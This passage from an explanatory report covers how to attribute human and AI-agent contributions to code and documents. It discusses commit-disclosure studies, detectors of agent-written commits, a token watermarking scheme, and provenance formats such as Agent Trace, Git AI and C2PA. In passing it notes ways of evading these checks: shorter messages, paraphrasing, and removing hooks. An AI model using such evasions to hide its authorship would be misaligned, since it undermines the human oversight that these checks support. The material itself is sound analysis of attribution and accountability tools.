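Business software raises the same questions with less at stake for anyone's career. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people who build AI products at one large multinational company. The interviews lasted about 30 minutes each, and two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes. The products included a chatbot for writing documents, as well as tools for code, charts, online courses and data entry, so the findings aren't specific to prose.

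Tracing who wrote what was technically difficult because several people and an AI might revise the same text repeatedly, then paste it into another company's program. The leader of a course-creation tool saw no good way to keep track, because users could edit anything. A data-management team marked AI-generated entries with coloured tags, but a tag disappeared after any edit, even a corrected comma, and the entry then appeared to be the user's work.

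Even a perfect trace would not show how much a contribution mattered. One participant imagined working out how all the ideas connect and having AI put them into words: "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine". Counting words would wrongly give AI all the credit for that work. Another participant asked whether a chart is entirely AI-generated if a person requested it and then directed each change, a question that counting words doesn't clearly answer.

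Participants also thought that users come to feel they own AI content after reviewing or revising it, and that crediting the AI would then be unsuitable. This evidence is second-hand because He and Do interviewed the people who make the products, not the people who use them. An experiment they cite by Draxler and colleagues also complicates the participants' view. People who had made postcards with AI declared themselves the authors even though they didn't feel that the text was theirs. A person's claim to credit is therefore a poor guide to what they feel they own, and an even poorer guide to what they wrote.

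### Contribution dissolution

A more radical objection is that there may be nothing to trace. Suppose Ana and Ben have to write a short report on a bug in their library. Ana writes in her notes that the program is crashing on empty files for the third time since March, and Ben writes in his that the spring release was rushed. They give both sets of notes to an agent to tidy up. Neither of them mentioned tests, but the agent writes, "The crashes recurred because the rushed spring release skipped the tests for empty files."

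Labels assume that each person's contribution exists before anyone labels it. An agent that reworks notes can change the argument along with the wording without the person noticing. Ana might read the draft and sincerely believe it was what she had meant. *Feels like thinking* (Requarth, 2026) suggests that writers who insist their ideas are their own may be unable to tell. Ben can't tell either whether a sentence in the draft is a view Ana would defend or just something her agent produced. The objection, sometimes called contribution dissolution, is that a more detailed log won't help, because the boundary between Ana's thinking and the agent's never existed.

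The steps behind the tidied notes can still be separated, because both sets of notes are on file. The claim about the tests is in neither set and first appears in the agent's draft, so Ana can label it as the agent's inference and check it. Steps stay separable when someone keeps the earlier version and the change is small enough to compare with the later one. Translations, literature searches and reference lists usually meet both conditions. It also helps to make the record early. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) wants researchers to keep a short record, as they work, of which choices AI shaped. Journals now ask only whether researchers used AI.

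The objection is much stronger for ideas that form in conversation. Suppose Ana instead discusses the crashes with an agent for an hour. She has a vague hunch about the release. The agent offers three explanations, she rejects two and rewords the third, and the agent adds the point about tests. The transcript preserves every word, but nobody can tell from it what share of the idea is hers, since the idea wouldn't exist without both contributions. The accurate label is a joint one, "Ana worked out the cause in conversation with an agent", and any percentage would be made up. Human colleagues have always had this problem and share the credit, but an agent won't ask for its share, so Ana will be tempted to keep all of it.

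When people and agents write together, it is easier to establish who is responsible for the text than who deserves credit for it. When the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg used AI while writing his autobiography, Denmark's culture minister concluded that he had not written the book himself. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, replies that an author is the person who can answer for a text and need not be its only origin. Ana can find out today whether anyone skipped the tests, and then stand by the sentence or delete it, without knowing who thought of it first. Other people can also test whether she understands it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematics departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when they hire, and less on papers alone.

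None of this helps Ben if the idea was originally his and the agent returned it under Ana's name. If nobody kept his notes, he has probably lost the credit permanently.

### Separate fields for credit and responsibility

A record can keep the two apart, as Co-authored-by and Signed-off-by do in Git. Some medical journals also ask for a guarantor, an author who answers for the paper as a whole. For the report on the bug, the fields might look like this:

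| Part of the report | Contributed by | Answered for by |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the crashes | Ana | Ana |
| Remark that the release was rushed | Ben | Ben |
| Claim that the release skipped tests | Agent, from both sets of notes | Ana, who checked the test records |
| Final wording | Agent | Ana and Ben |

Separate fields make it possible to show that a human is responsible without hiding an agent's work. COPE's reason for keeping AI tools off the byline applies only to the last column. The Leiden signatories already ask authors to disclose their tools, so they could accept the middle column, as long as it is a description and not an honour.

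The fields would not settle which column should count towards jobs and prizes. OpenAI's August statement already separates the two by attributing the arguments to the system and the responsibility to the company. One of the declaration's authors, whom Harris quotes anonymously, called it "extremely political" to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. The declaration ties credit to responsibility so that people who want the credit have a reason to make sure the work is right. Guo's proposal keeps some of that incentive by treating the acceptance of responsibility as a contribution that deserves credit.

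A person named in the last column may also be unable to answer for every part of the work. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, together with the company's model Claude. He said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The proof consists of 17 million lines of machine-checked code that no human has read through. Alpöge can safely answer for its correctness because the checking program has verified it, but this check doesn't explain the argument. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The last column would be more useful if it stated what each person answers for. The Leiden Declaration already lists correctness and the accuracy of citations as separate duties, and a third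 entry could cover the ability to explain the argument.

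## Do contributors disclose agents' work, and can missing labels be recovered?

Separate fields for credit and responsibility only help if people fill them in, and contributors to open-source code often don't. As remedies, researchers have tried inferring from the finished work whether an agent made it, and building a hidden signal into the work as it is made.

### How often contributors credit a tool

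In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) studied 14,300 commits dated January 2023 to December 2025 from 7,393 GitHub repositories. Kraishan searched commit messages for the names of AI tools and for phrases such as "AI-generated", then sorted the results with 77 text patterns.

| What the message contains | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit credit ("generated by Copilot") | 4,215 | 29.5% |
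| Thanks for help ("ChatGPT helped") | 142 | 1.0% |
| A tool's name without credit ("Adding Copilot support") | 9,260 | 64.8% |
| No AI term | 683 | 4.8% |

The third row includes commits that are merely about a tool, so the gap between mentioning a tool and crediting it may not all be the deliberate vagueness that Kraishan sees in it. A developer who adds Copilot support to a program may have written every line by hand and have nothing to disclose. The table also doesn't show how common AI use is, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for AI terms.

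The 29.5% also depends heavily on which tools are in the sample. Commits that mentioned Claude gave explicit credit 80.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for GitHub Copilot and 8.6% for the code editor Cursor. Claude commits account for about 70% of all explicit credits, and without them the rate among commits that mention a tool drops from 31% to 12%. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the mix of tools partly reflects the choice of search terms.

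The trend over time has the same weakness. Explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% in late 2025. Kraishan takes this as a sign that a norm of openness is forming, but much of the rise could come from more people using a tool that credits itself. Copilot's rate reached only 7.4%, while Claude's was high throughout.

Kraishan could also see how other developers responded in the pull request for 3,239 of the commits. When the message gave explicit credit, 38% of comments contained a question, compared with 31% when it only mentioned a tool. The average number of comments was also higher with explicit credit, at 3.7 versus 3.1. The number of reviews hardly differed, and the tone was close to neutral in both groups.

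This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears a backlash. However, only 311 of those commits gave explicit credit, and the comparison group includes changes that add support for an AI tool, which would draw different questions anyway. About 93% of the whole sample also came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), where there may be few strangers to object. The paper's stated method excludes such repositories.

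### Why labels are missing

Kraishan suggests that developers stay vague to manage what their peers think of them. That is plausible, but Kraishan inferred it from commit messages without asking any developers. The suggestion also doesn't explain why people credit Claude nine times as often as Copilot, since users of both presumably have the same worries.

Tool settings explain the difference better. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a credit to the commit message, and users can replace that credit with any text, according to *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026). Users and administrators can turn off the credit trailer that Cursor adds. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its editor, Visual Studio Code, in three consecutive releases. Many labels, and many missing labels, therefore reflect a default setting rather than a decision about disclosure.

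Some projects also tell agents not to credit AI. Developers often leave instructions for agents in repository files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked for these files in 22,854 popular, active repositories and found them in 26.3%. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting AI and 3.5% require it. Among files with rules on pull-request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it. A language model classified the rules, so the percentages are approximate, but the pattern is consistent with many projects' policies, which favor disclosure during review. If a project prohibits crediting AI in commit messages, a missing trailer may just mean that the agent followed instructions.

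A label can also disappear after the contributor has added it. Many maintainers squash a pull request when they merge it, which replaces its commits with a single new one. If Ben squashes Ana's patch and writes a new commit message, her trailers are lost from the project's main history, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

### Agents that leave no signature

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) is a census of more than 180 million repositories. It covers three snapshots of public code, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four kinds of trace, and the table gives an example of each from the first snapshot.

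| Trace | Example | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own account | OpenHands | 7,972 commits |
| Fixed wording in the commit message | Replit | 385,668 commits |
| A suffix on the developer's name | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers |
| Only a configuration file | GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects, with traces in under 0.5% of commits |

Agents in the last row are "silent" because their changes appear under the developer's own name, so the configuration file is the only clue. Configuration files for Cursor appeared in 28,909 projects and those for Windsurf, another AI code editor, in 3,601, but neither tool left any trace in commits. A configuration file shows that someone set up a project for a tool, but not whether anyone used the tool or which commits it wrote.

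An agent's work is easy to undercount even when the agent signs it. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in the October 2025 snapshot, but searching only for its account would have returned 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Almost all the others had a signature in the commit message.

How much work an agent appears to do also depends heavily on whether one counts commits or pull requests. AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, contains 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. In commits the order reverses, with 843 from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. According to the census, this is because Codex's work usually arrives through squashed pull requests, which erase its name, while Claude Code commits directly.

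The researchers checked 495 detections by hand. Account matches were always right, but in the latest snapshot about 10% of matches on message text and 13% of matches on author names were wrong. Some of the wrong name matches were people called Claude. The totals are still lower bounds on agents' activity, because this kind of search can't find commits where an agent left no detectable trace, and nobody knows how many of those there were. In projects with at least one detectable agent commit, detectable agent commits rose from 1.6% of all commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding commits by conventional bots.

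### Who repairs agents' pull requests

Missing labels also affect what researchers can learn about the quality of agents' work. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents and 5,044 labelled as human from the same popular repositories. They looked for later pull requests that corrected these within 30 days. Two people judged a sample of the possible fixes, and a language model judged the rest.

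Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of those labelled human. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Of the 263 confirmed fixes to agents' work, 69.6% came from the same agent, 27.4% from people and 3.0% from other agents. Among agents with more than a handful of fixes, Codex had the highest share made by people, at 38.4%.

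Takerngsaksiri and colleagues give agents too much credit when they conclude that agents largely finish their own work, because "same agent" only means the same product. If Ana noticed a fault in her patch and told her agent to repair it, the fix would count as the agent's own, since the data record who opened the fix but not who found the problem.

The human group also includes some agents' work. The pull requests come from AIDev, and Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels human, which found an agent's identifier in 5.0% of them. If agents' work does need more fixes than people's, these mislabelled cases make people's work look worse and so understate the gap.

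### Telling agents apart, and telling agents from people

When a label is missing, a detector may be able to identify an agent's work from the work itself. The detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of agent-made work that it flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It used 41 features of the commit messages, the pull request's structure and the code, and reached an F1 score of 97.2%. The most informative feature was how often commit messages ran over several lines, and Ghaleb found that the way agents describe changes distinguishes the agents better than the changes themselves do.

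That score is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex wrote 65% of them. For Claude Code, the rarest of the five agents, the classifier correctly identified only 57% of pull requests and misclassified most of the others as Devin's. The unweighted average F1 score across the five agents is about 89%.

The classifier distinguishes between five agents and has no category for people. If Ana wrote a pull request by hand, the classifier would still label it as the work of one of those agents. Ghaleb says the method can expose undisclosed AI use under a person's own account, but did not test this. The result is useful to a maintainer who already knows that an agent did the work and wants to know which one.

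Horikawa and colleagues attempted the harder task of separating agents' commits from people's. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and used signatures to label the work of five agents. Then they removed the signatures and trained detectors on the remaining data. They tested the detectors on repositories that were not in the training data and kept agents' commits at their actual share of 5.9%.

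Given one random commit by an agent and one by a person, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be agent-made 86% of the time, but its precision was only 33% and its recall 50%. In every 1,000 commits, 59 come from agents. The detector would flag about 88 commits, of which 29 are agents' and 59 are labeled human, and it would miss the other 30 agent commits.

The detectors rely mostly on message length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human one has 10. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the ranking score of one of their main detectors fell from 79% to 54% for Claude Code, barely better than chance. A user could defeat such a detector by asking the agent to write shorter messages. People's messages have also grown longer since 2020, which makes detection harder.

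The detectors performed poorly on agents absent from their training data. One tuned on the other four agents caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Scores also changed over time, even with no change to the detector. The ranking score for Copilot fell from 83% in July 2025 to 61% in May 2026, then recovered to 78% by August. The temporary drop may have occurred because Copilot's message templates became rarer for a while. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, did no better than these detectors, scoring about 80% on a smaller sample when given 16 examples.

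The true precision could be somewhat higher than 33%. Work counted as "human" if no signature was found, so some apparent false alarms may be unsigned work by agents. However, people who deliberately remove a signature may also rewrite the message, which these tests don't cover.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would only label Ana's patch "agent", without showing which of the three agents wrote line 35.

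### How many accusations would be false?

Low precision is partly a matter of arithmetic, and a much better detector would still have the problem. As an illustration, suppose agents write 10% of commits, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of people's. Out of 1,000 commits:

- Agents wrote 100, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- People wrote 900, and the detector flags 45 of them.
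- Of the 140 flagged commits, 45 are human, which is about 32%.

In general, if agents write a share *p* of commits, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of people's, then:

```
human share of flags = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + d·p)
```

The same imaginary detector does much worse where agents are rare:

| Agents' share of commits | Share of flagged commits that are human |
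|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 5.9% | 46% |
| 1% | 84% |

This is why a test with equal numbers of agent and human commits can mislead. The real detector above wrongly flags about 6% of commits labelled human, close to the figure in the illustration, but it catches only half of the agents' commits, compared with 95% in the illustration.

Because the detectors rely so much on message length, they will tend to wrongly and repeatedly flag people who explain their changes carefully. A maintainer who sees five flags against one contributor may take them as five separate pieces of evidence, when they all stem from the contributor's habit of writing long messages.

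Horikawa and colleagues describe a real dispute of this sort. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI had provided only autocompletion. The commits had no signature, and the available evidence doesn't show who was right. The maintainer could have avoided the argument by closing the pull request for being too large to review.

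A flag is a reasonable prompt for a closer look or a polite question, but a bad basis for banning someone. The researchers advise maintainers who need to know which commits an agent wrote to require disclosure, for example with an automatic check for a trailer. They also want the makers of agents to record attribution in signed data that survives edits and squashing. That would help with code, but people often copy prose out of the system where agents wrote it, and any attached data is lost.

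### Signals inside the text

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Implicit Execution Tracing, a method that hides attribution in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often has several good options. After "the tests", for example, "failed" and "broke" might suit equally well. The method nudges each agent towards different options. A single choice isn't enough to identify the agent, but a long run of them forms a pattern.

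While an agent writes, the system repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would come next.
2. A keyed function uses the agent's identity and the preceding token to shuffle the vocabulary into an order that looks random.
3. The system adds a faint wave to the scores in that order, which raises some and lowers others, and then undoes the shuffle.
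4. The model chooses the next token from the adjusted scores.

Someone who later has only the text, plus the keys, can recover who wrote what:

1. For each candidate agent, the checker repeats the shuffle at every position and notes whether the token in the text sits high or low on that agent's wave.
2. The checker averages these values over a window of 64 tokens, then moves the window along by 16 and repeats. The agent with the highest average is the likely writer.
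3. The checker tracks how far the leading agent is ahead of the runner-up. A lasting change in this margin suggests that another agent took over, and a running total of the changes locates the boundary.
4. Each segment goes to the agent that dominates it, and the order of the segments gives the handovers.

The method recovers only the handovers that are visible in the finished text. It can't detect that two agents worked in parallel, or that one advised another without writing anything that survived.

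In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 94% to 96% of tokens to the right agent. All the agents ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the checker could not rely on differences between models. Two language models that saw only the text got 19% to 32% right. A simpler classifier, which learned each agent's vocabulary from its first reply, got 80% to 84% right without any hidden signal. Compared with that classifier, the signal cut errors from 16–20% to 4–6%.

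The checker worked without agents' names or marked boundaries. Accuracy also hardly changed when the researchers replaced names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. They did not test paraphrasing, translation or rewriting by a person, which are much more serious threats because the signal consists of the exact tokens and rewording removes it. Each replaced token also stops the checker from reading the next one correctly, because the shuffle depends on the previous token.

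Code would probably be harder to attribute than prose, since its grammar leaves fewer free choices. The reviewing agent's ten lines in Ana's patch might also span only one or two windows. As described, the method attributes every segment to one of the candidate agents, so it would wrongly attribute a paragraph Ana wrote herself to an agent. A minimum score might prevent this, but the main experiments included no human-written passages.

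Nian and colleagues do not address who should hold the keys. An operator needs its agent's key to write the signal, and a checker needs the keys of every agent that might have contributed. If only the operators hold the keys, an outsider has to take a company's word on whether its own agent wrote a harmful passage. If the keys are public, anyone can forge another agent's signal. An independent body could hold copies and run checks on request, but it would need keys from every operator involved. For Ana's patch, those operators include at least the company behind her agent and the project that runs the reviewing agent.

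## How can each part of a work product be tied to whoever made it?

One way to tie each part to its maker is to record who made it while the agents are working, and to keep that record with the product. This is simpler than using detectors or hidden signals to recover authorship afterward. Some formats for these records describe lines of code, while others describe a picture, a document or a finished software package.

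### Agent Trace, field by field

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification for recording which lines of code came from AI. The company behind the Cursor code editor published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a draft for comment. The specification defines only a data format, the trace record, which any program may write or read. Some of its fields hold a hash, a short code that is computed from some content and changes if the content does.

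| Field | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Version, ID, time | The version of the format, a unique code for the record, and when a tool wrote it | Yes |
| Revision | The exact version of the project that the record describes; in Git, the commit's hash | No |
| Tool | The program that wrote the record | No |
| File | The path of each file, with the conversations that contributed to it | Yes |
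| Conversation | One exchange with an agent, with an optional link to the transcript | Yes |
| Line range | The first and last line that came from the conversation | Yes |
| Contributor | A type and, optionally, a model identifier | No |
| Content hash | A hash of the lines in the range, for finding them again if they move | No |

The contributor type has four values. *Human* means that a developer wrote the code directly, and *ai* means that AI generated it. *Mixed* covers AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. *Unknown* is for code whose origin nobody can determine. A tool normally records the contributor once per conversation, but it can override this for a single range, such as when one agent hands over to another.

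Suppose Ana's patch consists of one new file, and Ben squashes the patch when he merges it. A record for the resulting commit might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7d0c5a52-3f0e-4c1b-9a77-2b6f1e8d4c30",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-20T10:15:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "8c1e4b7a09d2f6335ea1c47b90d8e26f1b3a5c7d"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/empty_files.py",
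    "conversations": [
      {
        "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "vendor-a/model-a"},
        "ranges": [{"start_line": 1, "end_line": 30}]
      },
      {
        "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "vendor-b/model-b"},
        "ranges": [{"start_line": 41, "end_line": 60}]
      },
      {
        "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "vendor-c/model-c"},
        "ranges": [{"start_line": 31, "end_line": 40,
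                    "content_hash": "murmur3:5be1c09a"}]
      }
    ]
  }]
}
```

This record leaves out the optional links to transcripts, one of which could lead a stranger to Ana's remark about her medical leave.

To find the origin of line 35, a program takes three steps:

1. It asks the version-control system which revision last changed the line. Git's command for this is `git blame`.
2. It finds the trace record for that revision and file.
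3. It finds the range that contains the line.

The answer here is model C, which the reviewing agent runs on. Line numbers in the record refer to the recorded revision, not the current file, so the program has to account for later edits. If someone inserts ten lines at the top of the file, line 35 becomes line 45, and a program that looked up line 45 in the old record would wrongly return the sub-agent's model.

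The lookup also needs the revision, but a record doesn't have to include one. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record omits it, so a tool can follow the specification and still produce a record that nobody can match to a commit.

### What an Agent Trace record leaves out

Ana's agent wrote the first version of lines 31 to 40, but the record has no way to show that. *Mixed* doesn't fit because it describes work by a person and an AI, not one agent rewriting another's work. A W3C PROV graph can express the rewrite as a derivation. In Agent Trace, the earlier version is visible only if Ben keeps the commits separate and the record for the first one survives.

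The record also identifies models, not agents. If Ana's agent and its sub-agent ran on the same model, their contributor entries would be identical. The tool field doesn't distinguish them either, because each record has only one, and it names the program that wrote the record. Only the separate conversations would suggest that there were two agents.

The biggest omission for accountability is that the contributor object has no field for a responsible human. It holds a type and a model identifier, so even a line that Ana typed herself would say only *human*. A tool could add her name to the record's general metadata:

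```
"metadata": {"org.example": {"responsible_human": "Ana"}}
```

But developers have no reason to make other tools look for it there, and the specification doesn't define what a person named in this way has agreed to. Cursor lists legal ownership, copyright and code quality among the things the format does not cover.

Cursor also deliberately doesn't specify where records are stored. A team could keep them in local files, a database or Git notes, which are comments that Git stores alongside a commit without changing it. But a record can't be part of the commit it describes, because adding it would change the commit's hash.

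Rebases and merges are harder. Rebasing replays a set of commits on top of a newer version of the project, and Git gives each replayed commit a new hash. The old trace records then point to commits that are no longer in the project's history. Jujutsu, another version-control system, avoids this with a change ID that stays the same through a rebase. For Git, Cursor says only that it expects different implementations and may revise the specification later. Ana's patch also needs somebody to combine records after the squash, because her agent's tool has a record of the first two models and the project's tool has a record of the third.

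Nothing in a record proves that it is true. The format has no signature, so anyone who can write to the store can change *ai* to *human*. The content hash doesn't prevent this, since it covers only the lines, not the statement about who wrote them. Cursor's examples also use murmur3, a hash designed for speed, not security.

By late November 2026 Agent Trace was still at version 0.1.0. Morph's *Agent Trace* (2026), a vendor's blog post from March, lists Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode as backers. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) saw early signs of adoption in April and advised teams to assess tools that use the format. Neither gives a count of projects that keep trace records. One small error suggests that few people check their records strictly. The formal schema accepts only version numbers with two parts, such as "1.0", so it rejects the "0.1.0" in the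 specification's own examples. (The record for Ana's patch says "0.1" for this reason.)

### Git AI and agents' own reports

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that fills in much of what Agent Trace leaves open. It works in four steps:

1. Git AI installs hooks in each supported agent. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set moment, in this case before and after the agent uses a tool.
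2. After each edit, the hook saves a checkpoint with the agent, the model, the prompt and the lines that changed. Git AI counts edits between agent runs as human.
3. When someone commits the code, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a log and attaches it to the commit as a Git note.
4. When a rebase, squash or similar operation replaces a commit, Git AI copies or merges the notes onto the new one.

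The company calls "detecting" AI code an anti-pattern and relies entirely on what agents report. This avoids the false accusations that detectors produce, but a line that no agent reports looks like a person's. Git AI's *Changelog* describes how this can happen by accident. Copilot's command-line program and the Codex desktop app renamed their tools, and Cursor added a new one. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI added support for it. The omission could also be deliberate, for example if the user had removed the hook.

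In June, Git AI's *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering* (2026) reported that several teams had lost notes, or found them on the wrong code, after squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks (personal copies of a project). Ana's patch could easily involve all three. Git AI fixed those cases, later rewrote this part of the program from scratch, and now tests it with random sequences of operations. As of December 2026, it still listed gaps in its support for a few commands, including the one that renames a file. Its home page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, answers the question "How accurate is Git AI?" by describing the method, but gives no error rate.

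Git AI attributes a line to whoever edited it last, according to its *Compatibility and Limitations* from early 2026. If Ben fixed a typo in line 35, the line would be attributed to him. The coloured tags that He and Do's interviewees described had the same flaw. In early 2026, copying and pasting a line or running a code formatter could also break Git AI's attribution.

Git AI records more about delegation than Agent Trace does. In 2026 it began linking each line to the tool call that produced it. For Claude Code, it also finds the transcript of each sub-agent and links it to the session that started the sub-agent. If Ana's agent were Claude Code, Git AI could therefore show that a sub-agent wrote lines 41 to 60 and identify the session that started it.

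The sample note in *git-ai*, Git AI's introductory page, also gives a human author and email address for every agent session. This is the closest either format comes to naming a responsible human, but it identifies whoever ran the session, who may never have agreed to answer for the code. Users can also set the name by hand, which Git AI allows for machines where Git's committer isn't the person coding. It isn't obvious whose name belongs in the note for the reviewing agent, which runs on the project's own server.

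Git AI claims that hundreds of engineering teams use it. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help measure the value of Codex's work, and Git AI's website now describes the product as part of OpenAI. OpenAI therefore controls a tool that customers use to compare its own coding agent with rivals. The open licence limits the damage this could do, since anyone may inspect the program or continue developing it independently.

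### Content Credentials for media and documents

A Git note is no help once a picture or report leaves the repository. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group, instead binds the record to the file itself. C2PA (2025) calls this record a Content Credential or manifest. It has three main parts:

- *Assertions* are statements about the file, such as how someone created it, what edits it went through, or what device captured it.
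- *Ingredients* are the other files that went into it. An edited photo lists the original as its parent, while material that someone fed to an AI model is an input.
- The *signature* covers a list of the assertions and their hashes, so a checker can tell if anyone has changed them since.

The standard's source-type field distinguishes between content generated entirely by a model, content enhanced by AI, content captured by a device and content edited by a person. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) adds guidance on marking the regions of a file that AI modified and on recording text prompts as ingredients. It also covers a dedicated AI disclosure, which C2PA says records the model's provenance and the degree of human oversight.

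Take the bug report that Ana and Ben had an agent write from their notes. If the agent's software supports C2PA, the manifest could hold the following:

| Part of the manifest | Content for the bug report |
|---|---|
| Creation assertion | An AI model generated the text |
| Ingredients | Ana's notes, Ben's notes and the prompt, all as inputs |
| AI disclosure | Which model, and how closely a person oversaw it |
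| Signature | The company whose software wrote the manifest |

A reader of the table would learn that Ben's notes went into the report, which protects him somewhat if Ana later presents the idea as hers. The table doesn't show whose notes each sentence came from, and nobody in it takes responsibility for the report.

The signature usually comes from the vendor of the software or hardware, as the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. That draft describes an addition that lets a person prove control of a digital identity and state their role in the file's history. Ana could use it to put her name to the report, though a role such as "editor" wouldn't necessarily mean she answers for every claim. The group has since released version 1.2 of its specification, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*.

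C2PA also allows redaction. If Ana's notes mention her medical leave, someone can remove the assertion that contains them and declare the removal in a later manifest. The original signature remains valid because it covers the assertion's hash, not its text. Readers can see that an assertion was removed, but not what it contained.

A valid manifest can still contain false claims. C2PA's *Content Credentials* says that the specifications should establish only that assertions are correctly formed, free from tampering and linked to the right file. A manifest can also become outdated if someone edits the file in a program that doesn't support the standard. C2PA argues that a later signer can still vouch for the file by adding a new credential. That may be enough for a newspaper photo, where readers mainly need to trust the newspaper, but it doesn't identify who made the unrecorded edits.

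C2PA released version 2.3 of the specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), in January, and imgkey's *specifications index* lists 2.4 as current. C2PA says version 2.3 extended manifests to plain text documents and that millions of people can already attach credentials through major platforms. Most of the uses it describes are for photos, video and other media, so it is less clear how often people attach manifests to ordinary reports.

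### Attestations for software packages

People who install Ana and Ben's library usually download a finished package, not the source code, so they need to know that the package came from that code. An attestation is a signed, checkable claim, and in-toto is a framework for making such claims about software. Each in-toto attestation contains a hash that identifies a file, the type of claim, and the claim itself. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a widely used type of claim that records which build service made a package, from what source and with what settings.

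For the release that includes Ana's patch, an SLSA attestation could show that an approved service built the package from a particular commit, but not that three agents wrote part of that commit. TODO Group, a community for people who manage companies' open-source work, warns that existing mechanisms may not fully capture which model or agent took part, what instructions it had, how much a human reviewed, or who took responsibility. It also points out that nobody can verify AI work by repeating it, since the same prompt may produce different code. People can still check the file itself and the recorded steps around it.

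TODO Group describes OpenFab, an experimental system that adds some of the missing information. OpenFab turns a request into a specification, writes the code and runs checks on it. If the checks pass, it signs a record of how the code came about. It can also require approval from a set number of people, and it prevents anyone from merging their own change. In Ana's case, this would give Ben's approval its own signed entry. That would be stronger evidence than his name on the merge, but it wouldn't prove that he read every line.

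Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005* takes a lighter approach and copies AI trailers from commit messages into SLSA's external parameters, the field for settings that come from outside the build service. The build service then signs them with everything else. This proves the trailers were there when the build ran, but not that they are accurate. The design offers cryptographic backing only for commits that an autonomous workflow makes on GitHub's automation service. In Ana's patch, the reviewing agent's ten lines might qualify, but her own agent's work would not if it ran on her laptop.

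### Using the formats together

The formats are more useful together. An investigator who finds a flaw in an installed package could use its SLSA attestation to find the commit, run `git blame` on the flawed line, and then use an Agent Trace record or Git AI note to identify the model. A team could also wrap a trace record in an in-toto attestation to add the signature it lacks. Both uses require the record to still point to the right commit.

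*Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) proposes naming people, bots and AI tools in three separate commit trailers (Acted-By, Executed-By and Drafted-With), with an optional signature. To make the signature survive rebases and squashes, Morrison would compute it over the commit's tree hash, which covers every file in the project, instead of the commit hash. This works if Ben squashes Ana's commits without changing the resulting files. But people usually rebase to bring in someone else's work, which changes the tree hash, so the signature no longer matches.

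| | Agent Trace | Git AI | C2PA | in-toto and SLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit described | Lines in one revision | Lines in one commit | A media file or document, and optionally regions of it | A software file, usually a finished package |
| Contributor types | Human, AI, mixed or unknown | Human, or a session with a named agent and model | AI-generated, AI-enhanced, device-captured or human-edited | The build service; AI only through extensions |
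| Responsible human | No field | Names whoever ran the session | Possible with an identity assertion | Possible with extensions such as OpenFab's approvals |
| Signature | None | None in the sample note | Yes, usually the software vendor's | Yes, usually the build service's |
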